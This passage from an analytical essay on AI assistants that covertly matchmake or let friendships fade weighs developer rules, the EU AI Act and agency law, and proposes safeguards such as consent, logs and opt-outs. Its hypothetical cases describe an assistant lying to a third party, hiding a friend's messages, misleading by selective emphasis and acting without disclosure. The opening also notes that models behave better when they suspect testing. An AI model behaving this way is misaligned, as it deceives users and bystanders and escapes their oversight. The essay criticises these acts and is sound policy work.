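Simulated residents are a further weakness. Language models can reproduce a group's overall pattern of cooperation without responding to each other as individual people do, and Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than with real ones. The town could therefore show what an assistant tries to do, but not how much it would change a real friendship. Models also often suspect that they are being tested, which makes a test that finds no misbehavior less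 reassuring. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* describes a model that misbehaved less when it stated that it was being tested.

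## What do current rules forbid, and what would an acceptable design look like?

A test in a simulated town could show that an assistant had hidden the reason for a booking, but the company running the test would still have to decide whether that counts as misbehaviour. The law and some developers' published rules help with that decision. The developers' rules are stricter than the law about what an assistant may do to Nadia, but neither gives Ruth much protection.

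### What developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standards that Anthropic trains Claude to meet, though Anthropic admits that Claude may not always meet them. If a company built Nadia's assistant on Claude, Claude's principals would be Anthropic, the company and Nadia. Claude should also consider Tom's and Ruth's interests, but it wouldn't act on their behalf.

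Under its honesty rules, Claude shouldn't tell even the white lies that many people think are fine, such as saying you love a gift you dislike. It should basically never lie to anyone it deals with, including the other side in a negotiation. That rules out the false report of Nadia's admiration in case 3, however happy it might make everyone. One reason Askell and colleagues give is that Claude talks to so many people. A kind lie between two friends may do no damage, but if Tom learns that assistants invent compliments, he has reason to doubt every compliment an assistant passes on.

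Claude can also break these rules without saying anything false. It shouldn't create false impressions through its actions or through selective emphasis, which rules out case 5 if the chosen fact gives Nadia a misleading picture of Ruth. It also shouldn't pursue hidden agendas. More generally, the constitution says that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

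That warning sign should work on an assistant that knows it is doing something dubious, but less well on one that sees nothing wrong with its matchmaking. Such an assistant might be comfortable telling Nadia why it booked the quiz night, but never do so because she never asks. Askell and colleagues partly address this problem by wanting Claude to volunteer information if it reasonably concludes that the user would want it. Nadia would surely want to know that someone had offered her an introduction, and probably that Tom would be at the quiz.

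The constitution's guidance on friendship could be read both ways. It describes "fostering isolation" as corrosive and "encouraging genuine connection" as a sign of real care. This counts against burying Ruth's messages, but an assistant could also take it as a reason to get Nadia and Tom into the same room. The constitution also calls paternalism disrespectful and says Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. An assistant that takes all of this seriously should suggest Tom openly.

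Ruth benefits from these rules mostly by accident. Claude should care about the other humans in a conversation, even those it doesn't work for, but Ruth isn't in the conversation. She just wrote some emails that Claude reads for Nadia. Claude never lies to her because it never writes to her. If her messages reach Nadia, they will do so because Nadia has a right to see them.

Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to fixed rules, because rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. They make exceptions where mistakes are so serious that predictability matters, or where individual judgement may not be reliable enough. An assistant's judgement of an old friendship seems unreliable in this way, since it knows the friendship mainly from written messages. Their reasoning therefore supports a fixed rule against burying a friend's letters, although the constitution has no such rule.

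OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI wanted its models not to steer users with an agenda, and in the version published that October, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow their use for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The company reorganised the document a year later and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It now has five central values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty, human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social norms. That is vague, but it seems to cover Ruth.

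OpenAI thinks a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency by replacing the person's judgement with its own (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

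This deals with the silent booking better than Anthropic's warning sign does, because it applies even to an assistant that has nothing to hide. Nadia's assistant may correctly predict that she would enjoy an evening with Tom, and it can tell her so, but she still hasn't agreed to meet him. Good intentions don't change this. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) treats benefiting humanity as OpenAI's own goal, not one for its models to pursue by themselves.

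Other parts of the Model Spec are less helpful. As Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance on memory, a model should use what it knows about a user silently or naturally where it can, without revealing private information. An assistant can reasonably book restaurants around Nadia's nut allergy without mentioning it each time, because she wants to avoid nuts. An assistant that picks the quiz night because of Tom is also using what it knows silently, but Nadia has never said she wants to see more of him.

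OpenAI has also changed the Model Spec's rule that a model should control and communicate its side effects. It used to be a "root" rule, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, and is now a "user-level" rule, which users can explicitly override. Ruth's loneliness would be a side effect of a tidier inbox, so Nadia may be able to tell her assistant to disregard it. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he relays an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference.

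He also complains that many of the new examples, including the silent booking, have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the Model Spec describes how models ought to behave. OpenAI concedes that the models people use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. These priorities would protect Nadia from an assistant that refused to stop, but she has no reason to stop an assistant if she doesn't know it is matchmaking.

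| Case | Claude's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Suggests Tom | Allows it | Allows it, and recommends something similar |
| 2. Books the event | Forbids it if the assistant is hiding its aim, and otherwise probably expects it to tell her | Forbids treating her likely agreement as agreement |
| 3. Reports admiration | Forbids it | Forbids it |
| 4. Sinks the messages | Forbids hiding them from Nadia, but offers Ruth little | Forbids deciding for Nadia, and asks for some care towards Ruth |
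| 5. Selects a fact | Forbids it if the selection misleads | Forbids it if the assistant has an agenda of its own |
| 6. Declines for her | Forbids it unless she has delegated such decisions | Forbids it unless she has delegated such decisions |

### The European ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation. A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But Article 5(1)(a), as adopted in 2024, applies only if a practice meets all of its conditions.

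| Condition | Nadia's assistant |
|---|---|
| Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Met |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Met by the lie to Tom, and arguably by the other secret cases |
| The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision | Plausible if Nadia gives up on Ruth without seeing her messages, doubtful for one evening out |
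| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show in case 6, where the assistant decides |
| This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to | Rarely met |

The third condition covers effects as well as aims, and the Act's preamble explains that a company doesn't have to intend the harm, so good intentions alone are no defence. The European Commission's *Guidelines on Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices* (2025) add that a system may learn on its own to manipulate people, for example by gaming the human feedback in its training. The company behind Nadia's assistant therefore couldn't escape the ban just by showing that nobody had programmed it to matchmake.

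Most well-meant arranging falls outside the ban because it doesn't meet the last condition, significant harm. Under the guidelines, harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic. Whether it is significant depends on things like how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed and how vulnerable the person is. One of the Commission's examples, a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to live more healthily and stop smoking, is very close to a benevolent assistant. The Commission doesn't count the discomfort of quitting as significant harm, because it is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. By that reasoning, the ban wouldn't cover an assistant that covertly arranges an awkward quiz night with Tom.

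Ruth's position is different because burying her messages brings her no benefit to offset the loss, and the ban also counts harm to "another person". If Nadia were the only person Ruth confided in during a serious depression, months of silence might well do significant harm. But losing an ordinary friendship probably wouldn't be enough. A regulator could try to argue that small losses add up across a million users, since the guidelines also mention scale, but it would first have to discover those losses.

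The Act's transparency rules help a little. Under Article 50, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. Tom would then know that software had written to him, but he still wouldn't know that Nadia had never said she admired him.

### What a human agent would owe Nadia

Much more law would apply if the assistant were a human secretary. American courts often consult the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's summary of the rules for people who act on someone else's behalf. Under these rules, an agent must act loyally for the principal's benefit and make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the principal would want to know or that matter to the job.

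A secretary who turned down an introduction without mentioning it, or who put a friend's letters in a drawer, would probably have broken this duty to inform. The silent booking is less clear, because a secretary who knew that Tom would be at the quiz might reasonably not have thought it worth mentioning. A secretary who chose the quiz because of Tom would not have that excuse.

Loyalty alone would not protect Nadia from any of this, because the secretary might sincerely believe that hiding the letters was for her own good. The duty to inform is more useful here because it doesn't depend on the secretary's motives.

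These duties probably do not apply to software. The Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense, so Nadia's assistant owes her nothing in law. Worse, a court might regard the message to Tom as hers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), an airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer about fares for bereaved travellers. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed and made the airline pay. However, the airline had put the chatbot on its own website, whereas Nadia only subscribes to her assistant, so a court might hold the provider responsible instead.

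The provider could owe Nadia an agent's duties if it had agreed to act for her and under her control. A company can try to avoid these duties by using its terms of service to describe the product as a tool. A legislature could impose them anyway, as states do on some professions. The duties would help Nadia a lot but Ruth very little, because the provider would have a duty to inform only Nadia, its principal.

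The Restatement's rule on consent is also useful to designers. A principal can approve conduct that would otherwise be disloyal if the agent acts in good faith and discloses the important facts. The principal can approve one particular act, or a specified type of act that might be expected in the ordinary course of the work. Nadia could therefore agree to a kind of surprise without knowing about each surprise in advance.

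### Why surprise parties are acceptable

Hardly anyone objects to surprise parties, though planning one looks like covert arranging. Friends may lie to the guest of honour for weeks, inventing a dinner and swearing other people to secrecy, all for the guest's own good.

The surprise party is easier to accept because the deception is short, the hosts always meant to reveal it, and the guest can go home early. People in this circle of friends also know about surprise parties and mostly like them.

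Suppose the hosts also invite the guest's estranged sister, hoping that the two will make up. Many people would find that much less acceptable, even if the reconciliation worked. The party is just as short and public as before, but the guest can't easily walk out in front of everyone, and being happy with surprise parties doesn't mean being happy for friends to manage a family quarrel. So when people approve of a type of surprise, they approve only of what they would expect it to include.

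| Case | Short? | Revealed? | Reversible? | Welcome as a type? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Books the event | The evening is, but the effects may last | No | Mostly | To some people |
| 3. Reports admiration | No, Tom goes on believing it | No | Hard, once he has acted on it | No |
| 4. Sinks the messages | No | No | Less so every month | No |
| 5. Selects a fact | No, the impression lasts | No | Partly, if she hears the rest | Hardly |
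| 6. Declines for her | The refusal is, but its effects may last | No | Only if the offer still stands | Only if she has delegated it |

A designer could plausibly turn only the silent booking into something like a surprise party. Revealing the others later wouldn't be enough. Nadia wouldn't enjoy learning after a year that the assistant had hidden 60 of Ruth's messages.

Nearly everyone affected by a surprise party, apart from the guest, knows about it and has chosen to take part. But when Nadia's assistant books the quiz night, Tom knows no more than Nadia does.

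### Rules for bringing people together

The most obvious rule is mutual acceptance, which the Agent Village used. It causes delay, since the agents could finish a negotiation in seconds and then wait most of a day for the people to respond. Refusals also hurt, because if Nadia accepts and nothing happens, she may conclude that Tom turned her down.

Designers can soften this by telling people only about matches that both sides have accepted, and by letting unanswered suggestions expire. Suppose 30% of people never open a suggestion, and half of those who do open it say yes. Nadia will hear nothing in 30% + 35% = 65% of cases, and the other person will have refused in 35 of those 65, or 54%. A refusal is still slightly more likely than not when she hears nothing, but she can tell herself that Tom didn't look, and she'll be right nearly half the time.

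Mutual acceptance also leaves the arranger free to decide which introductions to propose, and whose agents make the offers can affect who does well. It doesn't reveal the introductions that an agent turns down before telling anyone. In the village, the software dropped 9,116 possible matches. If each involved two of the 239 people with agents, that is about 76 per person over the month. Few people would want to make that many extra decisions, but someone who wondered what they had missed could manage a list of that length.

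A second useful rule is that the assistant should give its reason for a suggestion, so that Nadia can disagree. But the true reason may be somebody's secret. Perhaps Tom has told only his agent that he has been lonely since his divorce, and his agent shared this to explain the match. An honest explanation would then reveal it to Nadia.

Tom's agent could ask him what it may pass on. This takes time, and if he says no, Nadia gets a suggestion with some of the reasons missing. She may then guess that there is something to hide. If the assistant said with every suggestion that some reasons may be private, the remark would give nothing away, but she would soon stop reading it. Agency law sensibly excuses agents from passing on facts if doing so would break a stronger duty to someone else. Agents still must not make up a different reason, and assistants shouldn't either.

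People who like surprises could give a standing permission instead of getting an explanation beforehand. The permission would need limits, because otherwise Nadia would learn almost nothing from it, as with the general announcement that meets the publicity principle. She might allow one arranged meeting a month, at a public event, with friends of friends but not colleagues or former boyfriends. The assistant could choose the event, but it could not write anything in her name or turn down other invitations to keep the evening free. The permission should lapse after a few months unless she renews it.

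This would spoil less of the surprise than it might seem. If the assistant books eight events a month and has an ulterior motive for one of them, the chance that any particular event is that one is only one in eight. She also won't know which of the thirty people in the room it had in mind. But if it books only one event a month, she'll know that event had an ulterior motive.

The larger drawback is that Tom should have agreed to surprises too, because otherwise he is included in one without his permission. If 40% of people sign up for surprises, independently of each other, both people will have signed up in only 16% of random pairs. The assistant could not secretly arrange most of the matches it would otherwise arrange, though it could still suggest them openly.

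Telling people afterwards may not undo the influence, so it works best alongside permission. For a quiz night, telling Nadia by the next morning is reasonable. For longer plans, the assistant should tell her about each step before taking another that builds on it. It then can't invite Tom to a second event until she knows about the first, which prevents it from staging a whole friendship before telling her. Telling her will make some good evenings a little less charming.

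### Records, and a stricter rule for pulling people apart

Nadia should be able to read what her assistant has done and correct it. Software that the assistant can't alter should keep the record, as in the simulated town.

How the log is organised matters as much as whether it is accurate. She needs a line for each person, such as "Ruth wrote nine times in March, and you opened two of her messages". She could then fix the problem by telling the assistant always to show Ruth's messages first. A chronological list of 4,000 sorted messages would be useless to her, even if it were accurate. A log organised by person could have exposed case 4 in a minute.

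This design has drawbacks. Some people will find it unpleasant to see their friendships as a table of figures, and may start answering messages out of guilt. A jealous partner could also use the log to see exactly whom Nadia talks to. She should be able to lock it or have it deleted after a while, even though deletion would destroy evidence of what the assistant did.

A log only helps people who look at it, which is one reason for a stricter rule about weakening ties. When an assistant introduces two people, they can judge the result, and Nadia can leave if she finds Tom dull. But if it lets a friendship fade, there may be no event that either friend could notice and object to. The loss also falls on the friend, whom the assistant doesn't serve. A reasonable rule is that an assistant must not make a particular person less visible to its user unless the user has named that person and asked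 it to. It could still filter out spam and put urgent work first, as long as a friend's messages don't stay hidden for long.

The stricter rule would allow what Shirado and Christakis's bots did in the laboratory. They raised cooperation by helping people to drop selfish partners, but each player was offered a choice about a particular partner and made it themselves. Similarly, Nadia's assistant could ask whether she wants to see less of Ruth, provided that it tells her why it is asking and accepts her answer.

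The rule favours whatever friendships people already have, including bad ones. An assistant would do less quietly to help someone whose old friends drink too much than someone who simply needs new friends. This seems acceptable because the assistant can still voice its concerns, and if it suspects someone of fraud, it can hold a payment and warn the user.

The rule also can't prevent every loss, since new friendships take time from old ones. But the assistant could track the effects of its own bookings. If Nadia's contact with an old friend drops by half in the months after the assistant starts filling her evenings, it should tell her once and let her decide whether the change matters.

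### People who have no agent

All of these rules depend on Nadia, or on Tom and his agent. Ruth has no log to read and no settings to change. One way to give her a say would be a public register that companies running assistants would have to check, like the list on which Americans can put their phone numbers to avoid sales calls. Another would be a standard line she could add to her emails, much as website owners use a small file to tell search engines which pages to leave alone.

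The opt-out would need careful definition. If it made assistants ignore Ruth completely, it would stop invitations as well as unwanted assessments, and cause the exclusion she was trying to prevent. A better version would stop assistants from drawing conclusions about her character or arranging meetings around her, and make them show her messages in order of arrival. Nadia wouldn't have to answer those messages, and she could still tell the assistant herself that she wants to hear less from Ruth, because that is her decision to make.

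A register has a privacy problem, because assistants can only respect Ruth's wishes if they can recognise her. To stop companies from studying her, she would have to give her email address or phone number to another organisation. Software can compare scrambled versions of addresses, so the register doesn't have to hand out a readable list, but a company that already has her address could still find out that she is on the register.

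Many people also lack the knowledge or energy to opt out. The model whose photographs ended up on MoltMatch would hardly have thought to object. An assistant should need a person's agreement before doing something as intrusive as creating a profile of them or speaking for them. An opt-out is more suitable for ordinary sorting, because no assistant could sort messages if it had to ask permission from everyone who writes to its user. Even then, Ruth could object only if she suspected that software was sorting her messages.
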